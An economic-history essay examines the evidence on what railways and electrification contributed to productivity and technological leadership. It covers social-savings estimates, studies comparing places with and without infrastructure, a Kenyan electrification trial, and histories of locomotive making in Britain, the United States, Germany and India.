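Some of the other simulations are more relevant to building capacity. If the United States had stopped extending its network in 1860, productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6 per cent lower, and if it had stopped in 1880, 2.6 per cent lower. Doubling the price of rail freight would have lowered it by 8.7 per cent. These estimates are probably too high because they allow the population to fall, but their relative sizes are still useful. A country whose railways were twice as expensive to use would have kept about two-thirds of the benefit, so having a network at all mattered more than having low freight prices.

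Markets also mattered. With the population fixed, removing every gap while keeping the railways would have raised productivity by 30 per cent, several times what the railways added. However, nobody knows how to remove every gap, while building railways was within Americans' ability at the time.

### India grew little, and mostly because of railways

India had almost 54,000 kilometres of railway by 1912, far more than Argentina's 32,000. Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2024), in *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective*, estimate what this network added to income per head, using growth accounting. The method divides economic growth among its sources:

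railways' contribution = s × (growth of railway capital per head) + φ × (growth of railway productivity)

Here s is the share of national income that goes to railway capital, and φ is railway revenue as a share of output. The productivity term measures how much better railways were than the transport they replaced, and estimates of it start from social savings.

Before the railways, moving a ton of freight one kilometre in India cost about 0.201 rupees at 1912 prices, by a mix of pack bullocks, carts, river boats and coastal ships. By rail it cost 0.015 rupees. Multiplying the difference by the 25 billion ton-kilometres that the railways carried in 1912 gives a social saving of 22.9 per cent of Indian output. But Indians would have shipped much less at the old prices, and allowing for this cuts the gain to 8.4 per cent.

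Passengers gained another 0.6 per cent, and railway profits came to 0.3 per cent. Spread over the 52 years from 1860, these gains amounted to 0.17 percentage points of growth a year. Investment in the railways themselves added 0.07 points. The total of 0.24 points a year raised income per head by 13.5 per cent by 1912.

This was over 60 per cent of all the growth in Indian income per head, but income per head rose by only 23 per cent in about fifty years, from $896 to $1,098 in 2011 dollars. In Argentina it nearly tripled, from $2,160 to $6,223.

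| Country or colony | Growth from railways (percentage points a year) | Total growth in income per head (% a year) | Railways' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.24 | 0.39 | 63% |
| Argentina | 0.34 | 2.06 | 16% |
| Brazil | 0.23 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Mexico | 0.29 | 1.63 | 18% |
| Cape Colony | 0.37 | 4.06 | 9% |
| Uruguay | 0.07 | 1.05 | 6% |

Railways raised output more in Argentina than in India but accounted for a much smaller share of Argentina's growth, because so much else was growing there. Argentina had about 24 times as much track per person. Freight revenue was 3.6 per cent of its output, compared with 1.9 per cent in India, so its economy made more use of its railways. Argentine wages were also higher relative to fares, so the time passengers saved was worth more.

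The Indian estimate rests on some generous assumptions. Bogart and colleagues compare railways with the transport of about 1850, whereas Fogel allowed for canals that Americans might have built later. They also assume that British investors, to whom the colonial government guaranteed a return, would not have invested in anything else in India. Freight rates before the railways are also uncertain. A rival set of figures puts the cost of road transport much lower, which reduces the gain from freight to 3.3 per cent of output. Carrying this through the rest of the calculation gives a total of about 8 per cent instead of 13.5. Bogart and colleagues consider those rates implausibly low.

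Other simplifications lower the estimate. It leaves out any effect of railways on the productivity of other industries and assumes perfect competition outside the railways. If Indian workshops and farms were also too small, the argument about American factories applies to India.

Even so, India is strong evidence that a large railway network is not enough for a high income, let alone for leadership. It is weaker evidence about the capacity to build, because British companies built the first main lines with British capital, and India imported most of its locomotives. Some of the gains also went abroad, to shareholders and to people who bought cheaper Indian exports.

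### Why electric motors took so long to raise productivity

The economic historian Paul David made the slow payoff from electric motors famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He drew on Warren Devine's research into how American factories had changed.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and how leather belts ran from these to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

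Manufacturers began using electricity to drive machinery in about 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside changed little.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This let them switch off one department while another worked late. A typical factory saved 20 to 25 per cent of its coal, but this had little effect on production costs because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of them.

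The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then rearrange the machines to suit the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and let in daylight through skylights. Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported in 1901 that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

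The benefits of giving each machine its own motor were well known by 1901, but most factories waited until the 1920s to do it. One reason was money. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group, and few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had made for belts. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

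Another reason was the supply of power, where building mattered. Factories bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919, generating the rest themselves. Over the same decade, the electric share of the power driving factory machinery rose from just under 25 per cent to over 53 per cent. Small firms that could not afford a power plant could now buy current from a utility, and Detroit's utility lent such firms motors and sent engineers to install them.

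David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that electricity became much cheaper in real terms after 1914–17, as utilities built large power stations and joined up their networks. Political changes helped by largely freeing utilities from regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money for regional systems. But firms did not redesign their factories until the 1920s, when favourable conditions for investment led them to build new plants.

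### How large the electric surge was, and who else had one

The statistics fit this story quite well. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. According to David and Wright, it then grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing, compared with 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole and 14 per cent in farming.

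Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, which makes a common cause more likely than a series of lucky inventions in particular trades. Factories also began to need less capital per unit of output, reversing a long trend, and the industries that electrified more tended to save more capital.

These figures measure the whole surge, not just electricity's part in it. David and Wright give a second cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. Ford's assembly line, a separate invention that worked better with electric motors, was also spreading at the time.

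Devine acknowledges that nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used one motor per machine. He instead uses engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities to date the change. His reconstruction is convincing, but it cannot show how much of the growth in any given year came from rearranging the factory floor.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, test the account on four countries, using a statistical filter to separate the underlying trend in output per worker from booms and slumps. For the United States, they find that most of the acceleration took place between 1906 and 1924, and that part of the growth of the 1920s was a boom. The trend therefore began to improve well before it became normal for each machine to have its own motor. Electricity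 could still have been a cause, since group drive was spreading in those years, but the break after 1919 looks less sudden.

Britain and Japan accelerated later. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1870 to 1913 and by 2.5 per cent from 1929 to 1937. Japan's growth rate rose from 0.9 per cent before 1927 to 3.1 per cent in the following decade. Ristuccia and Solomou find that the timing follows the spread of electricity, which was much faster in the United States.

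Germany does not fit the pattern. Its productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1925 and 1938, but it had grown almost as fast in its better periods before the war, and it never fully made up the ground it lost between 1913 and 1925. War and its aftermath may plausibly have hidden the effect of electrification, but a theory that can explain both a surge and its absence needs other supporting evidence. We can conclude only that electricity probably contributed a good deal, because the comparison covers just four countries and a period disrupted by war and depression.

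### Large gains do not make a leader

Social savings depend on how bad transport was before the railways, so a country can have a large saving because it started a long way behind. Rail freight was 13 times cheaper than the alternative in India and less than four times cheaper in Uruguay, which had good rivers. This is one reason the social saving was so much smaller in Uruguay, although Uruguayans were several times richer than Indians.

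The American models also remove railways only from the United States and leave out its rivals. Showing that railways helped the United States overtake Britain would require British estimates for the same years, made with the same method. Even then, Britain's gains would probably look small, however good the British were at building railways, because they had canals and coastal shipping as alternatives.

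## Comparisons of places with and without railways or electric power

Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to model a hypothetical United States without railways. A more direct approach is to compare real places with and without railways or power lines.

Comparing places with and without railways or electric power can mislead because companies and governments choose where to build. If a company lays track to towns that are already growing, those towns will do better than others even if the trains contribute nothing. If a government builds in poor regions to help them, the comparison will understate the benefit. Economists therefore look for places that gained access for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a village that got a station only because it lies on the straight line between two cities.

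These studies usually use a straight line between two cities, or some other accident of geography, to predict which places would get a railway, and then check whether those places grew faster. The predictor is called an instrument, and it is valid only if it affects growth through the railway alone. If a good road follows the same route, the estimated effect of the railway will include the effect of the road.

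### Swedish towns and their neighbours

Sweden's early railways come fairly close to an experiment. In 1855 parliament put a naval engineer, Nils Ericson, in charge of the main lines. He routed them through the interior, partly to develop neglected regions and partly for military reasons, and critics ridiculed his "horror of waterways and towns".

Berger and Enflo (2014), in *Locomotives of Local Growth*, compared 81 towns, 22 of which had a railway by 1870. The connected towns were already somewhat larger but had not been growing significantly faster. Between 1855 and 1870 their populations grew 27 per cent more than those of the other towns. The estimates were similar or larger when Berger and Enflo used straight lines between the main cities, or two early plans for the network, as instruments. Towns on routes that were proposed but not built by 1870 did not grow unusually fast, which suggests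 that the railway itself caused the faster growth.

But some of the new residents might otherwise have lived in the next town. Take two towns of equal size, only one of which gets a railway:

growth of the connected town = n + g + m

growth of the unconnected town = n − m

difference = g + 2m

Here *n* is growth the towns share, *g* is new growth the railway creates in the connected town, and *m* is growth it draws from the other town. If the railway creates no growth but moves 10 of every 100 people from the unconnected town to the connected one, the comparison still shows a gain of 20 percentage points. Any benefit the railway brings to the whole country is part of *n*, so it drops out of the comparison.

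Berger and Enflo compared connected towns with towns at increasing distances from the railway network to see whether the connected towns had drawn people from nearby. The connected towns gained about 26 per cent in population relative to towns at least 10 kilometres from the network, 15 per cent relative to towns at least 50 kilometres away, and only 1 per cent relative to towns at least 90 kilometres away. One would expect this pattern if the railway drew people mainly from nearby.

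The last figure has a wide margin of error, from a loss of about 13 per cent to a gain of about 17. A timber boom was also attracting migrants to northern Sweden at the time, which may have helped the most remote towns grow. Still, the gain shrinks fairly steadily with distance, so relocation probably explains a good part of it.

Being early mattered more than having many lines. After 1870 private companies connected most of the remaining towns, and by 1890 these had more railway connections per inhabitant than the early group. Yet they have never caught up in population, and the lines built after 1870 had no measurable effect on town size. This supports the view that the first to build can gain a lasting advantage, at least where people can move freely, as they could within Sweden after it abolished internal passports in 1860. Moving between countries is usually much harder.

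### More patents, but not newer ideas

Dan Wang's argument holds only if building increases invention, not just population. Perlman (2016), in *Dense Enough To Be Brilliant*, tested a version of this on American counties, using about 700,000 nineteenth-century patents. A county's patents per head doubled in the twenty years after a railway arrived.

Many of these counties had produced few patents or none, so doubling the number added little to the national total. The mid-century surge in patenting came mostly from developed places that already had good transport. Perlman's main estimate is that better transport, including canals and steamboats, explains only about 8 per cent of the century's rise in patenting.

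To predict which counties would get a railway, she also used an instrument based on straight lines from 14 ports to the largest towns of the Midwest and the western South in 1830, when railway building had barely begun. This raises her estimate of transport's share to over 20 per cent, but the new estimate is so imprecise that the two may not really differ. The lines also follow settlers' routes west, so counties on them might have gained from the settlers as well as from the railways.

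When Perlman included both market access and the amount of land close to a railway or waterway, only local transport had a clear effect on patenting. Transport within about five miles mattered more than transport within fifteen. This suggests that the extra patents did not come mainly from railways giving inventors more customers. However, her measure of market access is rough, and a county's first railway improved both market access and local transport, so she does not rule out a role for larger markets.

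To test another possible explanation, that railways brought new ideas, Perlman listed about 4,000 words and phrases associated with new technologies, such as "vulcanized", and measured how soon each appeared in a county's patents after its first use anywhere. Railways did not make them appear sooner. Inventors in newly connected counties first patented machines for local work, such as processing cotton or grain. Later they patented railway couplers and devices for clearing snow from the tracks, and eventually medicines and furniture.

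Perlman attributes the increase to the towns that grew up around the stations, which had the lawyers, draughtsmen and banks an inventor needed. Some of the increase may therefore be in patenting rather than inventing. Either way, it is not evidence that railways moved these counties closer to the technological frontier.

Railways helped inventors work together. In *Collaboration and Connectivity*, Berger and Prawitz (2023) studied nearly 2,400 Swedish municipalities between 1840 and 1910. After a railway arrived, inventors were more likely to share a patent. In towns the extra partnerships seem to have been local, while rural inventors also teamed up with people elsewhere. Partnerships increased only among inventors in places with railways. Inventors also tended to move to these places, which could produce the same pattern. But the number of joint patents per inventor rose too, so migration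 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the inventors who moved were the keenest to collaborate.

### Cheap power and American factories

Electricity took decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, and most accounts attribute the delay to the time factories needed to reorganise. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds that a lack of cheap power was also an important reason.

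Early transmission lines could not carry power far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore measured the productivity gap between heavy and light users of power in urban counties within 70 kilometres of a plant, and compared it with the same gap in counties farther away. This comparison cancels out advantages that helped every industry in a county, such as a good harbour, and improvements that helped one industry everywhere.

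By 1920, output per worker had grown about 10 per cent more in the heavy users than in the light users, after subtracting any such difference in counties without hydropower nearby. The advantage had begun to appear by 1900, long before the national surge of the 1920s. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without using their locations, they found the familiar long delay. Electricity therefore seems to have raised output per worker quickly where it was cheap, but slowly in the country as a whole because it reached many places later.

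This is some of the best evidence for the importance of building, since a country that extends its power lines sooner should get the gains sooner. But it doesn't isolate the effect of building capacity, because whether a city had suitable rivers nearby was a matter of geography. The factories also bought more machinery when they electrified, which would have raised output per worker in any case.

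Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, separated out the effect of machinery using reports on 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina. The reports cover 1905 to 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10 per cent relative to those that did not. Their total factor productivity, which allows for the extra machinery and power, rose by 9 per cent.

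Damron infers that the mills rearranged their machines so that materials moved through more smoothly, because most of the gain did not come from extra equipment, and the mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. He could not observe the layout of any mill, but mills that relied entirely on electricity were more productive than those that also used steam or water power, which fits his explanation.

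Damron's design is weaker than the one based on hydropower, because the mills chose when to electrify. He compares each mill with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between good and bad mills but not the effect of, for example, a new manager who installed motors and made other improvements in the same year. He looked for an instrumental variable and found none that he trusted.

His evidence on other North Carolina factories helps to explain which ones went without electricity. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Large parts of the state had no transmission lines nearby, so a factory there would have had to generate its own power. Corporations were also much more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital, which owners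 needed to buy motors even where there was a power line.

### Dams and the growth of counties

Over a longer period, cheap power also changed where Americans lived. In *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams*, Severnini (2014) compared counties that had large dams with combinations of similarly suitable counties that had none. He identified the suitable counties using a 1990s engineering survey of the country's hydropower potential.

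In 1947, industrial electricity cost about 45 per cent less in counties with dams built before 1950. After 30 years, population density in these counties was 51 per cent higher than it would have been without the dams, and after 60 years it was 139 per cent higher. Dams built after 1950 had no statistically significant effect. By then high-voltage lines could carry power over long distances and other power stations had become more efficient, so a county no longer needed its own dam to get cheap electricity. In the published version of the paper, Severnini (2023) describes the effect of the later dams as modest.

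The counties with older dams kept growing even after their neighbours could get power almost as cheaply. Severnini attributes roughly half of their growth over 50 years to the advantages of already having many workers, customers and suppliers. As in Sweden, the places that got infrastructure first stayed larger after others caught up on infrastructure.

However, these counties may have grown at the expense of others. Severnini found only small effects on nearby places, but the new residents could have come from anywhere in the country. He cites a study by the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that built dams and other infrastructure in the South from the 1930s. In their model, losses elsewhere in the United States offset the gains that the valley's industries made by clustering together. Cheap power could still have helped the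 country directly by lowering costs.

Good local comparisons can therefore show that infrastructure raises output, population or patenting in the places that get it, but not whether a nation gains on its rivals. When a mill moves from Massachusetts to Tennessee for cheaper power, the United States has the same number of mills as before, so counting Tennessee's gain as national growth overstates the effect. If the mill had moved from Lancashire instead, the United States would have gained on Britain, even if the world as a whole had gained nothing. Such moves between countries could be one of the main ways a country benefits from building infrastructure, but studies that compare places within a single country do not measure them.

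### Grid connections in rural Kenya

The strongest design is a randomised trial in Kenya. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) worked with the country's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities. Each already had a transformer, but about 95 per cent of the homes around it had no connection. A lottery determined which communities received subsidies, so those with and without subsidies had the same prospects on average.

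An electricity connection usually cost households $398, in an area where most people earned less than $1,000 a year. In 25 communities the sampled households could connect free, and nearly all did. In another 25 they were offered a connection for $171, and about 24 per cent accepted. Supplying a connection cost $1,226 on average, or about $739 if everyone in a community connected at once. Lee and colleagues estimate from the prices people accepted that the average household valued a connection at $147.

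They surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection. The families had a little more electric equipment and spent less on kerosene, but they used only about 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, compared with 190 in an average Nairobi home. People worked somewhat more hours and were more satisfied with their lives. Their assets, spending, health and children's test scores did not measurably improve. An index of economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between households), with a margin of error of about 0.12, so a large average gain is unlikely, at least within three years.

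The contrast with North Carolina is partly between factories and homes. A cotton mill already had looms to run and a market for its cloth, whereas most of the Kenyan households farmed, and gained a light bulb and two sockets. The trial also tested only the last few hundred metres of the grid, since both groups of communities had a transformer, and the government had prioritised connecting schools, clinics and market centres. So the trial does not show what Kenya would lose without its grid, or what reliable power would do for Kenyan firms.

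Another likely reason is that complements to electricity, such as appliances, were missing. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) contrasts Kenya with the United States of 1935, when the federal government began its own rural electrification programme. When each country's programme began, income per head was about eight times higher in the United States than in Kenya. The American government also helped families to finance appliances, and promoted farm uses such as cooling milk and spraying crops with water. Kenyan households received a connection and basic wiring, but no help to buy anything that would use much power.

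Credit was a problem. When interviewers asked about a hypothetical price of $171, 58 per cent of households said they would pay it, but only 27 per cent said so if they had to find the money within six weeks. A similar share accepted the real offer, which gave them eight weeks to pay. Roads and local industry may matter too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of India's rural electrification programme, which raised non-farm employment more in villages where the price of guar, a local crop, was booming.

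Within Kenya, the households that were willing to pay more for a connection also seem to have gained more from it. The number of types of appliance they owned rose by 83 per cent, but it did not rise among households that would connect only at a low price. Those willing to pay more were richer and better educated on average. But few households paid, so most of the differences between the two groups' outcomes could be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues ranked households by an index of education, income and similar measures, the top quarter did not gain more than the rest, so money and schooling may not be the complements that matter most.

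There is some evidence against the idea that the benefits of infrastructure depend on complements such as existing industry. Kline and Moretti found that the Tennessee Valley programme helped farming counties as much as those that already had factories. Missing complements remain a plausible explanation for the Kenyan results, but the trial varied only the price of a connection, so it did not test this. A trial that gave some villages electricity alone, and others loans and appliances as well, would test the explanation directly.

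## National histories of railway building

Comparing whole countries can show whether those that built the most railways also took the lead in railway technology. It is cruder than comparing places within one country, but comparisons within a country cannot show whether railways helped that country overtake its rivals. Comparing countries requires knowing how large each one's network was and whether its own firms designed and made the equipment.

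| Country | Route length in 1850 (km) | Route length around 1900 (km) | Who made most of its locomotives by 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10,000 | 30,000 | British firms |
| United States | 14,500 | 311,000 | American firms |
| Germany | 5,900 | 64,000 | German firms |
| India | 0 | 40,000 | British firms |

The British and American lengths are round numbers from standard historical statistics. The German figure for 1850 comes from *Railway Construction (1850–1873)* (German History in Documents and Images), and the later one from *The Development of the German Railroad System* (Heinze and Kill, 1988). *Railways in Colonial India* (Bogart and Chaudhary, 2012) puts the Indian network at 24,752 miles in 1900, longer than Britain's.

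### Britain sold railways to the world

Britain opened the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, and engineers came from abroad to study it and buy equipment from British firms. In *Railroads and German Economic Growth*, Fremdling (1977) finds that the British iron industry gained significantly from railway building in other countries, a gain he thinks historians too often neglect.

Britain was therefore the first leader in railway technology, and a major exporter, without having the longest network. By 1850 the United States had more railway but still bought many of its rails from British ironworks. Britain's small home market later became a weakness. *Colonialism and Technological Choice* (Kerr, 1995) notes that British locomotive makers relied heavily on exports and faced American and German competitors who could sell more at home.

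### American mechanics copied, then redesigned

In 1828 the Delaware and Hudson Canal Company sent a young engineer, Horatio Allen, to England to buy locomotives. George Stephenson, the leading British railway engineer, gave him all the help he could, and Allen ordered four. One of them, the *Stourbridge Lion*, made the first locomotive trip on a commercial American railway in August 1829. It was too heavy for the track, and none of the four ever hauled the company's coal.

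American mechanics learned from these engines anyway, as Heydinger (1954) describes in *The English Influence On American Railroads*. The West Point Foundry in New York, which had assembled the *Stourbridge Lion*, built a locomotive for a South Carolina railway the following year. Matthias Baldwin, a Philadelphia jeweller who had become a machinist, got his chance when a railway hired him to assemble two engines shipped from England. He measured the parts, made drawings and in 1832 built a close copy that ran at about 28 miles an hour. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Locomotive Manufacturing* also traces his success to this assembly job. By 1861 his company had built 1,000 locomotives.

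Copies of English engines did not suit American railways very well, because American track was lighter and had sharper curves. John Jervis, an engineer in New York State, replaced the rigid front wheels with a small four-wheeled truck that could swivel, and American makers quickly adopted it. In 1836 a locomotive by William Norris of Philadelphia climbed a slope of about 7 per cent with two cars and 53 passengers. An English railway magazine called the feat "utterly impossible", but the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway bought 17 of Norris's engines.

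The United States took about a decade to move from importing locomotives to building its own. The South Carolina railway imported 14 British locomotives between 1834 and 1836, even though it already had American ones. According to Heydinger, the last of the early imports were eight engines that reached a Pennsylvania railway between 1838 and 1841. He set out to show how much American railways owed to England, so he had little reason to exaggerate how early they stopped buying locomotives there.

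Americans took longer to replace British rails. Robert Stevens of New Jersey designed the type of rail that became standard in the United States, but he had it made in Britain. In 1842 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad needed seven shiploads of English rail to reach the coalfields at Cumberland, and it needed a London bank's help to pay for them. American engineers could be at the frontier of locomotive design while their railways still depended on foreign iron and money.

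### Germany started later and caught up

Germany was still a loose confederation of states when its first steam railway opened in 1835. Its engineers adopted the entire English system, including the distance between the rails. Heinze and Kill point out that this spared the engineers the early failures but also held them back. The engineers thought the English system could not be improved, so their first lines reflected English practice from several years before.

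When the line from Leipzig to Dresden opened in 1839, an English locomotive pulled the train, although one built in Dresden was ready. Two years later, the Borsig works in Berlin and the Maffei works in Munich were producing locomotives, according to the European Route of Industrial Heritage's *On the Industrial History of Germany*. Borsig began with American models and produced its own design in 1843, according to WordDisk's *Beuth (locomotive)*. The company later became the largest locomotive builder in Europe.

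Fremdling attributes the rise of Germany's modern iron industry to demand from railways, and finds that between 1840 and 1860 railway building helped the domestic iron industry considerably more in Germany than in the United States. In the late 1840s German mills could not roll enough rails, so railways imported them, but Germany later became a net exporter of rails.

Germany became a maker of locomotives without being especially good at building railways cheaply. In 1836 the promoters of the line from Cologne to Minden expected it to cost 4.4 million talers. It had cost 13 million by the time it opened in 1847, about a quarter of Prussia's annual budget. The early Indian lines went over budget by a smaller proportion, costing almost £20,000 a mile instead of the expected £12,000. One German line is not a fair sample, but the comparison suggests that cost control does not explain why Germany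 became a locomotive maker and India did not.

### How buyers became makers

Early locomotives broke down often. In 1831 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway usually had only six or seven of its 24 engines fit for use. A railway therefore needed skilled mechanics nearby, and mechanics who could rebuild an engine had most of the skills to build one. Thomas Dotterer's machine shop in Charleston assembled the South Carolina railway's first locomotive in 1830, rebuilt it after the boiler exploded in 1831, then began building its own. The Baltimore and Ohio leased its repair shops to mechanics who maintained its equipment and also built locomotives for other companies.

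These shops could become factories only if somebody ordered engines from them, and the rules for choosing a supplier could help. In 1831 the Baltimore and Ohio held a locomotive competition that required a wheelbase of four feet, so that the engines would stay on the track through its tight curves. The usual English engines were too long, which gave local designers a chance, and a Pennsylvania firm won. Russia's government acted more directly in 1843 by hiring three American locomotive builders to make engines for it in Russia.

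Local engineers mattered too, as Ding's theory predicts. German states had founded technical schools in Berlin in 1821 and Karlsruhe in 1825, before they had any steam railways. The railway boom cannot have produced these schools, so they are better evidence for Ding's theory than America's later engineering schools.

The effect of tariffs is harder to judge. Fremdling notes that France had high tariffs on imported rails and depended on imports much less than most countries. But Germany also depended on them less, as its rail production grew rapidly. A tariff on rails also makes railways more expensive, so a government may have to choose between building a network quickly and helping its own ironworks. Without British rails, American railways would probably have grown more slowly, at least in the 1840s.

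### Railways and large-scale management

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways were the first modern business enterprises. The owner of a cotton mill could oversee everything in one building, but a railway had crews, stations and workshops spread over hundreds of miles, and a mistake could send two trains towards each other on the same track. American railways therefore hired salaried managers, gave each a defined area of responsibility and collected regular reports on traffic and costs. In Chandler's account, large manufacturers and retailers later used similar methods.

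If he is right, building railways helped the United States in industries unrelated to transport. This benefit would be much larger than cheap freight, and most estimates of what railways added to national income would not include it.

One objection is that some of these management methods came from abroad. Louis McLane, the president of the Baltimore and Ohio, studied English railways in detail in 1844, and Heydinger reports that this led to a management plan his company used for years. One company's plan does not refute Chandler, since Americans may have improved on what they borrowed, but it makes the length of American lines a less complete explanation for the methods. Bogart and Chaudhary describe how the Indian railways also had separate departments on the British model. Their directors sat in London, so Indian businesses had less chance to learn from them.

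### India bought its locomotives

India's first passenger line, 20 miles long, opened in 1853. *"Fire-Carriages" of the Raj* (Sharma, 2010) puts the country's network at 325 kilometres in 1855 and over 8,000 by 1870. Bogart and Chaudhary put it at about 15,000 kilometres in 1880 and 40,000 in 1900. By the early 1900s India had the world's fourth-largest network, but Brazil had six times as much railway per person.

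In India, the colonial government chose the routes, and companies incorporated in Britain built the first main lines. More than 90 per cent of their shareholders were British. If a company earned less than 5 per cent on its capital, the government made up the difference. Bogart and Chaudhary conclude that this guarantee weakened the incentive to keep costs down but sped up construction.

Sharma reports that India bought more than 14,000 locomotives from Britain between 1850 and 1940 and made slightly more than 700. The newspaper Business Standard gives similar figures: 14,400 from Britain and 3,000 from other countries between 1853 and 1947, and 700 made in India between 1865 and 1941. By the newspaper's figures, Indian workshops supplied about 4 per cent of the total. The newspaper credits unnamed economic historians, who may be the same ones Sharma used, so its figures only weakly confirm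 Sharma's.

The railway workshop at Ajmer in India was making locomotives by 1895 and built several classes of them, according to The Victorian Web. The best known, the F class, had first come from a Glasgow factory 20 years earlier, as Indiapicks' *Locomotives* explains. Some accounts overlook Ajmer's engines and claim that India made none. History Today's *Iron Demons to Break British Mettle* dates the first Indian-built steam locomotive to 1950.

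India had workshops that could make locomotives, but most of them, such as those at Lahore, stuck to repair and assembly. The American builders Baldwin and Dotterer also started with this kind of work, but went on to build engines because nearby railways ordered them, while the Indian railways kept ordering from Britain.

Indians also had little access to senior technical jobs. Ajmer's senior staff had trained in Britain, and an official commission of 1916–18 complained that India still depended on "imported personnel". *Technology in Colonial India* (Roy 2014) adds that Indian foremen gradually replaced British ones in the railway workshops, and that engineers often adapted British standards to local conditions. By independence in 1947, the public services had enough Indian engineers to lobby successfully for more engineering colleges. India therefore gained much skill from its railways,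 but mostly in building, running and repairing them.

### Colonial policy or a poor economy?

Historians disagree about why the railways did so little for Indian industry. Sharma blames the British investors and officials who controlled the railways. In CSIS's *How Britain's Colonial Railways Transformed India*, the railway historian Christian Wolmar says he thinks Britain could have trained Indian workers and used railway spending to stimulate the economy, but chose not to. British locomotive makers depended on exports, so they had an obvious reason to want to keep the Indian market.

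Others emphasise that India had little industry for railways to stimulate. Chaudhary and Bogart (2013), in *Railways and Indian economic development*, note that India's manufacturing sector was small, so few factories could take advantage of cheaper transport. Roy points out that even the safest borrowers in Indian ports paid two or three times London interest rates. Sharma's own account partly supports this view. India's metal deposits were mostly in remote areas, and importing finished equipment was more profitable than developing them. An independent Indian railway company might also have imported its equipment, at least at first.

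Roy also objects to the idea that colonial rule prevented industrialisation. Factory employment in India grew from almost nothing to two million by 1940, largely in cotton and jute. However, Indian mill owners could choose their own machinery and sell cloth to anyone, whereas a locomotive maker in India had only a few possible customers, most of whom answered to London.

Purchasing policy seems to me the better explanation for locomotives, because India had plenty of demand. India bought an average of over 150 locomotives a year from Britain for 90 years, whereas Baldwin averaged about 35 a year while building his first thousand. The Indian orders came from many companies and were for different track widths, so one factory could not have supplied them all, but they could surely have supported several. Japan's experience also supports this explanation. It opened its first railway in 1872,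 almost 20 years after India, and was making three quarters of its own carriages by about 1900. Carriages are easier to make than locomotives, though, and Japan differed from India in many ways besides governing itself.

For Indian industry as a whole, the shortage of capital and the small manufacturing base probably mattered more. Comparing the cost of an Ajmer locomotive with that of an imported one of the same class would help settle the narrower dispute over imports. If Ajmer's were no more expensive, the imports would be hard to defend on commercial grounds.

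### What a colony can show

A large railway network is not enough to make a country a technological leader. India had one of the largest in the world, yet it was not at the frontier of railway technology and made few locomotives.

India's railways are a much weaker counterexample to the claim that the capacity to build is enough, because much of the capacity behind them belonged to Britain. Dan Wang could reasonably say that India never had the combination of factories, engineers and local control that he thinks makes China inventive.

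Colonial rule probably gave India more railways than it would otherwise have had by 1900, while making it harder for Indian firms to supply them. China, which was formally independent but weak and under foreign pressure, had far fewer railways. Kerr concludes that formal colonial rule worked to India's advantage, at least for railways.

Argentina may be a fairer test than India, because it governed itself while relying on foreign builders. It guaranteed foreign railway companies a return of 7 per cent, more than India did, and grew rich without becoming a leader in railway technology. Depending on foreign builders therefore did not always leave a country as poor as India.

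## National histories of electrification

Unlike railways, which other countries copied from Britain, electric power did not begin in any one country. Britain, France, Germany and the United States built their first central stations (power stations that serve many customers), electric trams and alternating-current systems within nine years of one another. Alternating current was important because transformers can raise its voltage, which makes it cheap to send over long distances.

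*The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) describes early projects that show how quickly electrical technology moved between countries. Paul Jablochkoff, a Russian engineer, caused a sensation in 1878 by lighting the streets around the Paris Opera. A year later the American Charles Brush set up a central station for street lights in San Francisco. Joseph Swan in Britain and Thomas Edison in the United States independently demonstrated lamps that suited ordinary rooms. Werner Siemens built an electric tramline in Berlin in 1879, and his brother William completed a six-mile electric railway in Ireland in 1883. Edison's showcase station in London opened six months before his station in New York.

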